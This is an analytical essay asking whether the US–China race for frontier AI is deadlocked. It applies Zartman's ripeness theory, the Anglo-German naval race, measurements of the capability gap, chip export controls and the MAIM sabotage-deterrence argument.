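# Can great powers be brought to recognise that the race to frontier AI is deadlocked?

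## What a deadlock is and what it takes to recognise one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the programmes that build their successors. Most of those programmes are in the United States, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China, at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power, and people in both countries commonly describe the contest as a race. The reason to win it would be to gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large and lasting enough for its holder to settle the rivalry on its own terms.

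Analysts disagree about whether either country can still get such a lead. A country that can has an obvious reason to carry on. But if neither can without unacceptable losses, and carrying on harms both, the race is deadlocked and both would gain from a negotiated alternative. An outsider's certainty about this is of limited use, because armies have fought on for years in deadlocks that foreign observers could see plainly. Researchers who study how wars end therefore ask when the people fighting come to believe that they are stuck.

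### Ripeness

The best-known answer comes from the political scientist I. William Zartman, who developed it in the 1980s from studying African conflicts. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that parties take up a proposal only when their own attempts to win have failed and the failure has become painful. An older school of thought holds that the diplomat's job is to find the right proposal, a deal between the parties' positions or outside them that both can accept. Zartman agrees that the deal has to be a good one, but he argues that good proposals have usually been available long before the parties take one up.

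At that point he calls the conflict ripe. His definition has two parts:

- The parties perceive a *mutually hurting stalemate*. They cannot escalate their way to victory, and staying where they are is painful to both, though not necessarily to the same degree or for the same reasons.
- The parties perceive a *way out*. Nobody needs a specific solution in mind. Each side has to think that a negotiated solution is possible, and that the other side thinks so too and is willing to look for it.

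*Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook for mediators by Zartman and de Soto, describes a stalemate as a conflict that the parties cannot win without unacceptable sacrifice. That qualification matters a good deal for an arms race. A side that could win only by ruining itself is still in a stalemate. A stalemate can also end while material conditions stay the same, because one government may become willing to sacrifice more than it was last year.

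Two images go with the theory. The plateau is the stalemate itself, flat ground with no end in sight. The precipice is a catastrophe, either just ahead or narrowly avoided, beyond which things suddenly and predictably get worse. Zartman treats the precipice as helpful but optional, since it gives the parties a deadline. (His plateau is unrelated to a technical plateau, which is a halt in the progress of AI itself.)

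Zartman's most important claim here is that a hurting stalemate depends on perception. It exists once the parties see themselves as stuck, "no matter how flimsy the 'evidence'", and not before, however clear the evidence looks to others. Objective conditions matter only because they give the parties something to perceive and a mediator something to point to.

El Salvador is one of his cases. In November 1989 the FMLN, the Salvadoran guerrilla coalition, launched the largest offensive of the civil war. Its fighters got into the capital and other main cities, but no popular uprising followed and the government stayed in place. The army could not crush them either. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations official who mediated there, later said that serious talks became possible with that offensive. The guerrilla leadership had been starting to think since 1988 that time was not entirely on its side.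 After the offensive, conservatives in the government had to face the fact that their army could not defeat the guerrillas.

Zartman also describes the change in terms of game theory, as the parties coming to see a prisoner's dilemma as a game of chicken. In both games, each player can press on or hold back. A player does best by pressing on while the other holds back, and second best when both hold back. The games differ in which result is worst. In a prisoner's dilemma, holding back alone is worst, so a player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, and even a perfect understanding of the situation doesn't change that choice. In chicken, the worst result is that both press on, so a player who expects the other to press on does better to hold back.

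Recognising a deadlock takes more than believing that the race harms both sides. A government can believe that and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because falling behind alone looks worse to it than racing together. A game of chicken doesn't lead straight to an agreement either, since each player would rather the other swerved. Zartman calls ripeness a necessary but not sufficient condition for negotiation to begin. Someone still has to act before the opportunity passes.

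Zartman also concedes that pain can make a party resist harder. During the Iranian hostage crisis that began in 1979, Washington assumed that rising pressure would make Tehran negotiate. Zartman accepts the view that Iranian leaders took the pressure as proof that the United States had not repented, and that no arrangement was possible while they believed this. He thinks talks with such parties do happen, but later, because ripe moments are harder to find.

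### What the critics say

Several scholars have called the theory circular because, they say, it judges whether a moment was ripe by whether talks began. Zartman replies that his critics confuse ripeness with its results, and that researchers can look for signs of ripeness before the outcome is known. These signs are leaders' statements of pain and impasse, casualty and cost figures, and remarks that a deal with the other side is possible. Some ripe moments also pass without talks, which could not happen if ripeness meant only that talks had started.

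This seems right, but a weak spot remains. Zartman limits the theory to "serious" or "sincere" negotiations, because parties sometimes talk to rest and rearm, and he admits that outsiders can hardly tell the difference at the outset. A defender of the theory could therefore dismiss any case of talks without ripeness as not serious. The theory escapes the charge of circularity only if researchers write down the signs of ripeness in advance, and Zartman lists measuring ripeness beforehand among the work still to do.

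The other general complaint is that the theory cannot predict. O'Kane (2006) tested Zartman's six propositions against the Northern Ireland peace process and concluded that claims to predict when a conflict is ripe do not hold up, because both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective. Zartman had already conceded most of this. He says the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will appear or when a party will switch from trying to break out to giving in. He claims only that it identifies the elements without which productive talks will not start, and he thinks stronger predictions would be possible only if people had no free choice. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as prediction. Either way, diplomats can use the theory as a checklist of conditions, but not to predict when a conflict will be ripe.

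A more damaging criticism comes from a case in which great powers settled without the pain the theory requires. *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict* (Amer, 2007) examines the war that followed Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in late 1978. Amer separates three levels: the Cambodian factions, the states of Southeast Asia, and the outside powers, with the Soviet Union backing Vietnam and the government it had installed, and China and the United States backing the opposition. After the last Vietnamese troops left in September 1989, neither Cambodian side could defeat the other, but neither faced defeat or found its position unbearable, so Amer calls this a stalemate that did not hurt. The factions compromised only between June and September 1991, possibly because China and Vietnam were mending relations and the factions feared losing their patrons. The outside powers had already agreed on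 a settlement in 1990, and Amer finds no hurting stalemate among them. They wanted Cambodia off the agenda because their strategic interests had shifted. He concludes that the theory may explain something about the factions but nothing about the powers.

Zartman leaves some room for this. Besides the hurting stalemate, which pushes parties into talks, he describes a "mutually enticing opportunity", a settlement attractive enough to draw them in. But he says he has found few real examples of talks that began that way, and he would class them as exceptions. One could also object that the powers sponsored the Cambodian war but were not its main combatants, so they lost little by giving it up. Frontier AI matters much more to the United States and China than Cambodia did to any country outside Southeast Asia. Still, Amer's case is evidence that shared pain is not the only thing that can bring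 large states to an agreement.

Most of the studies that Zartman counts as support for his theory concern civil or regional wars, and none concerns a peacetime competition between great powers. They cover Zimbabwe, Namibia and Angola, Mozambique, the Philippines, Cyprus, the Iran–Iraq war and similar conflicts. Scholars were still debating the theory's scope in 2022, when the journal *Ethnopolitics* published a special issue on it, *Revisiting the “Ripeness” Debate*.

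### Three meanings of "stalled"

Someone who says that the AI race has stalled may mean that the technology has stopped improving, that the rivals have drawn level, or that neither can win. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

A technical plateau may not leave the United States and China in deadlock. Suppose that larger training runs stop producing better systems while American companies are a year ahead. If that lead is enough to settle the rivalry, the United States has won. If it isn't, China can spend the year catching up with American systems that are no longer improving.

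Two sides can be nearly equal at a given moment without being deadlocked. If the best Chinese and American systems perform alike this month, one may still be about to pull ahead because its makers have ordered more computing power or found a better method. A side that is level but gaining has good reason to continue. Richard Holbrooke, the American mediator in Bosnia, faced this problem in October 1995. He judged that the battlefield had reached an equilibrium, or was about to, but the Bosnian president's side had been advancing. Holbrooke had to work to convince him that the advance had probably gone as far as it would go.

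A deadlock requires neither equal strength nor a halt in progress. The Salvadoran guerrillas never matched the government in conventional strength, yet neither side could defeat the other. In AI, the United States could stay nine months ahead of its rival indefinitely while both countries' systems improved every quarter. That would be a deadlock if a nine-month lead were too short to be decisive, if neither side could change the gap without sacrificing more than it was willing to, and if the effort were hurting both.

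Anyone arguing that the AI race is deadlocked has to show that the situation is harmful as well as that neither country can win. *Ripeness revisited* (Zartman, 2007) describes a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", in which nobody can win and nobody minds much. This kind of stalemate can last because it keeps the future open and doesn't force anyone to make a risky decision. An AI race that neither country could win might be like this for a long time if it brought both of them growth and military improvements.

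### Three grades of recognition

The race to frontier AI is deadlocked if continuing it harms both sides and neither can win without losses it considers unacceptable. If the race is deadlocked, governments can recognise this to different degrees.

1. *One-sided*: one government believes D and the other does not.
2. *Mutual*: both believe D, but neither need have any idea what the other believes.
3. *Common knowledge*: both know D, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end.

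If only one government recognises the deadlock, saying so would strengthen its rival's expectation of winning, so that government may do best to keep quiet and keep building. Mutual recognition can leave both governments doing this. Each has privately concluded that the race is pointless but thinks the other is still playing to win, and reads the other's occasional conciliatory remark as a trick or a sign of weakness. Once the recognition is common knowledge, either government can offer to talk without revealing anything new.

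Ripeness as Zartman defines it falls between mutual recognition and common knowledge. The hurting stalemate requires only that both sides see it. For the way out, each party must also believe that the other is willing to search for one. Zartman calls the expectation that a rival will repay concessions with concessions "requitement". An event that both sides watch, each knowing that the other is watching, can supply several levels of knowledge about each other at once. The Salvadoran offensive was probably such an event, because each camp could see its own failure and that the other had seen it.

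The two governments need not recognise a deadlock together. Dean Pruitt, a psychologist who recast Zartman's idea of ripeness as a theory of readiness, stresses that parties can do so for different reasons, at different speeds and even at different times. In *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, Cantekin proposes using readiness theory first, to understand each party separately, and then ripeness theory, to map how the two coordinate.

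It also matters who within each side perceives the deadlock. Stephen Stedman's study of the Rhodesian negotiations that led to Zimbabwe's independence found that the military's perception of the stalemate was crucial within each party, and that a change of leader could bring about that perception even when circumstances had stayed the same. In the AI race, the equivalent people might be security officials, party leaders or company executives. Recognition by a foreign ministry alone would do little to change its state's position.

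### From wars to arms races

Most of the evidence about ripeness comes from wars, but a deadlock is harder to notice in an arms race. Casualty figures are among the plainest signs of a hurting stalemate, and a government in an arms race doesn't receive them because few people die. It does feel the expense and the diplomatic friction, but it chose both and can defend them as investment.

A deadlock is also harder to recognise in an arms race than in a war, because both sides keep advancing. A failed offensive leaves the front line where it was, and Zartman and de Soto treat such failed escalations as direct evidence of a mutual stalemate. In an arms race, every escalation succeeds in one sense, because the new ship sails or the new model outperforms the last. The builder's position relative to its rival hasn't changed, but that is much harder to see, especially when the rival's programme is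 partly secret.

The worst harms that people fear from an AI race are in the future: a war over a looming lead, or systems that their makers cannot control. In South Africa, the white government and its opponents negotiated an end to apartheid between 1990 and 1994 without a mediator, and Zartman holds that an impending catastrophe moved them more than present casualties did. In principle, then, expected harm can create a hurting stalemate, as present suffering does in a war.

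The precedent is less comforting in its details, because F. W. de Klerk could extrapolate from losses he already felt. Zartman and de Soto describe what he saw in 1990: his government could no longer give the white minority security and prosperity, contain the black majority or claim legitimacy abroad, and the harm from these failures was steadily growing. The catastrophe lay ahead, but the trend toward it was already visible at home. Leaders who are asked to stop an AI race because of a disaster with few or no precedents have less to extrapolate from, and they may doubt that the precipice is there. Zartman's precipice is a point where things *predictably* get worse, and people disagree about whether that can be predicted of an AI race.

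Zartman considers preventive diplomacy unpromising because evidence of a stalemate tends to come late, after the parties have tried everything else. Ripening a conflict can therefore mean escalating it until it hurts, which is why he calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship". Escalation does terrible harm in a civil war, and it may be unusable as a method with a technology whose worst failures might leave no one able to learn from them. But Zartman adds that few if any studies exist of conflicts that the parties settled early, so his pessimism rests partly on a lack of research.

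### The Anglo-German naval race

Before 1914 Britain and Germany ran an arms race in which both sides could count the main quantities. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who directed the German programme, used his navy laws of 1898 and 1900 to pursue two German capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones. That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he reasoned that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power.

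In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that a leading naval annual rated as equal to two or three older ones. In Germany, Tirpitz switched to the new type. A 1906 law set a rate of three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised it to four a year for the next four years. Ship design never reached a plateau during the race, and by 1914 *Dreadnought* itself was out of date.

The 1908 law set off a panic in Britain. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, warned the prime minister that Liberal members of parliament would revolt at about £38 million extra for the navy. The cabinet settled on four new dreadnoughts at once and four more by the spring of 1910 if Britain needed them. Lloyd George then included the ships in his People's Budget of 1909, which raised new taxes. The House of Lords rejected the budget, so the government called an election, stayed in power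 and passed the budget in April 1910.

Germany could not do the same. Its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, most of the national budget already went to the armed forces, and the Reichstag resisted new taxes. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor until he resigned in July 1909, was coming to believe that Germany could not afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe.

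The historian Dirk Bönker writes that the naval race between Germany and Britain was over almost as soon as it began, and that clear-headed observers in both countries recognised this right away (*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

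Those numbers alone would not have proved the point, because Germany was only four ships short of Tirpitz's ratio in this type of vessel (two-thirds of 45 is 30), which is one year's building at the 1908 rate. The budget was stronger evidence. Britain had shown that it would answer each German increase, even if that meant a constitutional crisis, and that it could find the money. A German who compared the two treasuries would have seen that the target would keep receding, even if the fleet lists made it look close.

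Several people in Berlin recognised early that the naval race was deadlocked. Critics inside and outside the government pointed to British financial superiority and the diplomatic damage, and argued for putting the army first. Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sought an understanding with London, and most of the civilian foreign-policy elite supported the effort. Tirpitz disagreed, arguing that Germany had already spent too much to stop and that the political coalition behind the fleet would react unpredictably if the government gave up. In Bönker's account, those who recognised the deadlock could not negotiate an end to it without Tirpitz, who held an effective veto over any naval agreement, and German navy leaders were still struggling in 1914 to admit that they had lost.

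Britain, meanwhile, had little reason to see a deadlock, because its naval superiority was secure. In February 1912 its war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks. Britain wanted a limit on shipbuilding so that it could hold its lead more cheaply. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war, but the British saw no reason to make that promise in exchange for a superiority they already had.

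Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy from 1911, publicly invited Germany to join a "holiday" from building warships. Historians disagree about how to read such proposals. Maurer (2014), in *Averting the Great War?*, calls Churchill's a remarkable attempt to halt the competition, whereas Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. The German government thought the initiative was nonsense, as Maurer (2015) reports. An offer to freeze a race can be read either way when it comes from the side that is ahead, and the side that is behind will usually take it as propaganda.

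By the definition, the naval race was not a deadlock, because Britain could stay ahead at a cost it accepted, and did. But Britain could not turn its lead into a settlement. Germany neither conceded nor signed an agreement, and the hostility fed by the race outlasted the contest over ship numbers. Bönker argues in 1914-1918-online that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but that its outcome added to German elites' panic about losing their country's place as a world power. He counts that panic as a necessary condition for the risks Berlin took that July.

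## Testing whether either side can still pull ahead

The mediators' handbook by Zartman and de Soto suggests testing for a stalemate by finding each side's attempts to escalate to victory and checking whether they failed. Threats, leaks and announced plans suggest that a party wants to escalate. An actual attempt is better evidence, but only its failure produces a hurting stalemate. One of their examples is the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1965. Both countries escalated. Pakistan found that it could not take Kashmir by force, and India found that it could threaten Lahore but not capture it. Exhausted, they returned to a ceasefire.

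One failed push may not convince a party that it is deadlocked, because it can always decide that it should have pushed harder. Israel and Hamas escalated in Gaza in early 2008 until they saw that neither could prevail, and an informal ceasefire followed. A year later they went through the same cycle at a higher intensity.

Some escalations are meant to bring about negotiations rather than victory. In 1988 Iraq repeatedly sent forces into Iran and withdrew them, to show that it could go further but would rather negotiate. Zartman and de Soto call this escalating "to call" rather than "to raise". A government that tightened export controls in order to trade them away later would be doing something similar.

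The capability gap is how far one side's best systems trail the other's, usually measured in months. The test is whether each attempt to pull ahead changed the gap, and whether the change lasted. This is harder to judge than whether a front line has moved in a war. An export control may take a year or more to affect finished models, because developers already have chips and projects under way. Nobody can observe what the gap would have been without the control. If the gap was eight months both before and after, the control may have done nothing, or it may have stopped China from catching up.

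That ambiguity matters less than it might seem for judging whether the race is deadlocked. If a measure holds the gap steady, the side that adopted it hasn't won the race, whatever else the measure prevented.

### How far apart the two countries are

The US government measures the gap through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it.

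CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. The American model whose ability was closest to V4's was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

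On CAISI's scale, V4 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored about 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4's.

DeepSeek's own tests showed a much smaller gap, putting V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It committed to its set in advance and included two that are not public, so developers could not have trained on their answers. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one competition test. But on PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% against 78%.

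Sources disagree on whether the gap between the United States and China is growing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index run by the private firm Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding fairly steady.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the gap shrinking, at least on cyber tasks. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, AISI judged that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Zhipu, or Z.AI) matched closed American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

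Then, in July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as resetting the race overnight, and in front-end coding, the building of web pages and interfaces, it had. K3 was the first Chinese model to take first place in a user-voted ranking of that skill. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

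The British and American institutes also tested K3 together, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest American models averaged 20 attacks that gave full control of the target, while K3 produced none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do rather than what the public can do with them. The testers did not say how many months K3 lags behind.

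Estimates that combine many tests put K3 some way behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi guessed that it trailed by about six months, and by at least four. He noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI built to put models from different years on one scale, lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If the score is right, K3 was about as good as earlier Chinese models had suggested it would be. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited Epoch for a gap of six to seven months and suggested that it could grow to nine.

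Some of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons often give similar answers because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. They gave different results in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to give 60% of the weight to private tests or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. But Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best model that anyone could download scored 32. Open models were therefore 26 points behind the leader, while China was at most 12 points behind. An American company could close much of the gap between open and closed models by publishing a strong model, but this wouldn't change the gap between the two countries.

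The same rebuild widened the lead over the top open-weight model from 3 points to 12, although no model had become better or worse. Earlier that month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap between the countries at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap of that size shows up clearly on some tests and not at all on others, as V4's results in mathematics and on PortBench illustrate.

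The best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best publicly available American ones. Whether that gap is growing or shrinking is much less certain, and the gap between the companies' unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

### What Washington has tried

The United States has tried to pull ahead mainly by restricting China's access to computing power. In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It began judging chips by performance density, roughly their computing power for their size, and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) covered a third round in January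 2025, which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said would squander the American advantage. The next administration declined to enforce it.

These rules left a large loophole, because a Chinese company could rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, since the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes a new rule that reverses it.

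The department released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a flagship training run needs. Chips already installed abroad come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

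Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose as preventing foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten national security. On its face, the rule is an attempt to escalate the competition rather than just match the other side. It also dropped an earlier control on exporting model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so the American effort now depends even more on chips.

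The available measurements do not consistently show that the gap grew over the first four years of chip controls. This could mean that the controls don't work, or that they had not yet applied to the chips that mattered.

The November rule is a better test, and its first reported effects are substantial. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, says that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Computing capacity inside China could not make up the loss, and Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027. The rule could also delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

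Some of that delay has a different cause. Chinese developers have been using distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and blamed companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to detect and block the practice. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. But one of the Reuters sources said the company has turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

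Because distillation needs a better model to learn from, it is a good way for China to follow closely but was never likely to give it a lead. Blocking distillation may lengthen China's lag.

It is too early to call the November rule a success or a failure. Foreign operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and the Commerce Department will decide case by case. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe. A delay at Moonshot or Zhipu would not necessarily delay China as a whole. After testing an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. The rule doesn't affect all of them equally.

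America's other advantage is money. Its companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, far more than their Chinese rivals. So far this spending has kept them ahead but has not clearly widened their lead. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier at much lower cost, partly because it costs less to follow than to lead. But the computing power American companies buy this year may widen the gap later, by supporting larger models or large numbers of AI systems working on research.

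### What Beijing has tried

China is trying to escape the controls by making its own chips. This went badly at first. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but that DeepSeek failed to train its next model on them and had to delay it.

DeepSeek and Zhipu have since been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China still struggles to make enough chips for training, and called 2027 critical for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks that having to use domestic chips could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to outside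 pressure. If he is right, the American escalation will work for a while, but the United States won't be able to repeat it.

Chinese companies have also released many of their best models openly, which has helped them win users. CAISI compared V4 Pro with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship. But open release is an odd way to seek a decisive lead, because the rival can download the model too. It makes more sense as a way to stop American companies from controlling the market, and by that standard it may be working even though the capability gap remains.

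The test is also hard to apply to China, because it requires an attempt to win and China may not have made one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If China has mostly been trying to keep up, its failure to overtake the United States is weak evidence of what a full effort would achieve.

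The record up to November 2026 looks like a stalemate, in which the United States kept its lead and China stayed close behind. But Washington began its most serious attempt to set back Chinese computing only that month, and Beijing may have a bigger attempt in reserve.

### Why a lead of months could still be decisive

People who think the race is winnable can accept all the measured gaps and still argue that six months is a short lead only while AI improves at its present speed.

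Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, which then help more. The loop could include chip design and production as well as software. The first country to enter it might improve its AI so quickly that its rival never got close again. All three scholars oppose racing for this lead, partly because at most one side can win it and that side might not be the United States, but they take the mechanism seriously.

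AI that speeds up research could widen a small lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the speed of research, and China gets the same speed-up when it reaches that level six months later. In those six months, the United States makes as much progress as it would have made in eighteen months at the old rate. China is still six months behind, but the difference in capability is three times as large. If the speed-up keeps growing with each generation, so does the difference. Measuring the gap only in months would miss this change. Thezvi similarly writes of K3 that the lag is fewer months than it used to be, but "the months are denser now".

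The need for chips strengthens this argument. Automated researchers need computing power to run and more of it to test their ideas, so a country short of chips would have fewer researchers and slower experiments. The American lead in computing hasn't yet produced a growing lead in models, but it might once machines do most of the research.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies all claim their models are already speeding up the companies' own research. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI (2026) claims in *Research acceleration* to have a system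 that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise a lot before progress speeds up. If a model writes most of the code but people must still choose the experiments and judge the results, research can go only as fast as those people work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and the agents are improving. Still, if automated research were already accelerating itself, frontier capabilities should be improving faster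 each year, but Epoch's index has climbed at a fairly constant rate since late 2024.

Even a real acceleration might not produce a decisive lead, because the advances could leak. Chinese developers can learn from published methods, distillation and spying, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A lead could also fail to turn into power. To settle the rivalry on its own terms, the leader would need something its rival couldn't withstand, such as a way to find and destroy nuclear submarines or an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such plans and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others stress that brilliant designs must still go through procurement and production.

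A decisive lead therefore requires the acceleration to be large, to stay ahead of copying, and to produce weapons or wealth before the rival adapts. Each of these could happen, and an American official who saw a one-in-five chance of all three happening might reasonably refuse to call the race deadlocked.

### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the race is deadlocked even if all those steps could happen, because any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it take a decisive lead. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

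On this reasoning, a country that is behind will be at the leader's mercy if the leader builds superintelligence and controls it, and in danger along with everyone else if the leader loses control. Both outcomes threaten the country's survival, so it has reason to accept serious risks to prevent them. It could begin with espionage, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each side knows that the other would do this, so neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the great powers' situation.

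If they are right, a growing lead would be self-defeating. The present gap is also small enough to support their case. By most current estimates, sabotage that merely delayed an American project by six months would erase its lead.

One objection to MAIM is that the threat is hard to believe. In mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, against a nuclear-armed state that has attacked nobody, because of a forecast about software. Covert attacks are less dangerous but may not work, since developers can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a damaged training run. An attack on a Chinese project could also mean an attack on a third country. The Chinese developer Moonshot recently dropped a plan to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and is now looking in Europe.

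The threat may not be mutual, either. Cyber sabotage depends increasingly on the quality of a country's AI. In the British and American tests, K3 got about half-way through an attack that the best American models nearly completed. Those tests had no active defenders and measured models rather than intelligence services, so they are weak evidence of what either state could do today. But the leader in AI could plausibly get better at both attack and defence, which would weaken the follower's threat just when the follower needed it.

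The other main objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Research is automated gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event. If Anthropic's 26% doesn't justify sabotage, it isn't obvious that 50% or 80% would, or that the other side could check the figure. A leader might pass the point of no return without crossing any line its rival had noticed, or the rival might panic and attack too early. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack even when the fear is unfounded.

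*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of this. It recommends that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let each other see some of what happens inside them. A defender of MAIM could add that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. Nuclear powers have deterred rivals while staying vague about what would make them use their weapons, and a serious chance of sabotage could likewise deter a leader who isn't sure it would happen.

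These replies are reasonable, but most of them describe a deadlock that governments would have to create. Without agreed signals and some transparency, the leading state could believe that its rival was bluffing and carry on. MAIM is still a prediction by the failed-escalation test. It would be confirmed only if a state made a real bid for dominance and sabotage stopped it, which would be dangerous.

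### Signs to look for

The following observations, if made by the end of 2027, would suggest that neither side can win. A deadlock also requires that the race harm both sides, which these observations would not test.

- The November 2026 rule has been in force for a year, the Commerce Department has granted few licences, and the best Chinese models are still four to eight months behind on private tests.
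- A Chinese company has trained a flagship model entirely on Chinese chips without falling further behind, and the next Chinese generation comes no closer to overtaking the United States.
- American developers have automated much more of their research, and the gap has grown neither in months nor in the difference between scores.
- One country has lost a growing lead through theft or sabotage and could not prevent it from happening again.

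Other observations would count against a deadlock:

- The gap widens over two successive generations of models, and Chinese chips do not make up the loss of overseas computing.
- A Chinese developer leads on private tests in most fields and keeps the lead when American companies release their next models.
- The leader's progress speeds up as it automates research, and the follower's does not speed up within its usual lag.
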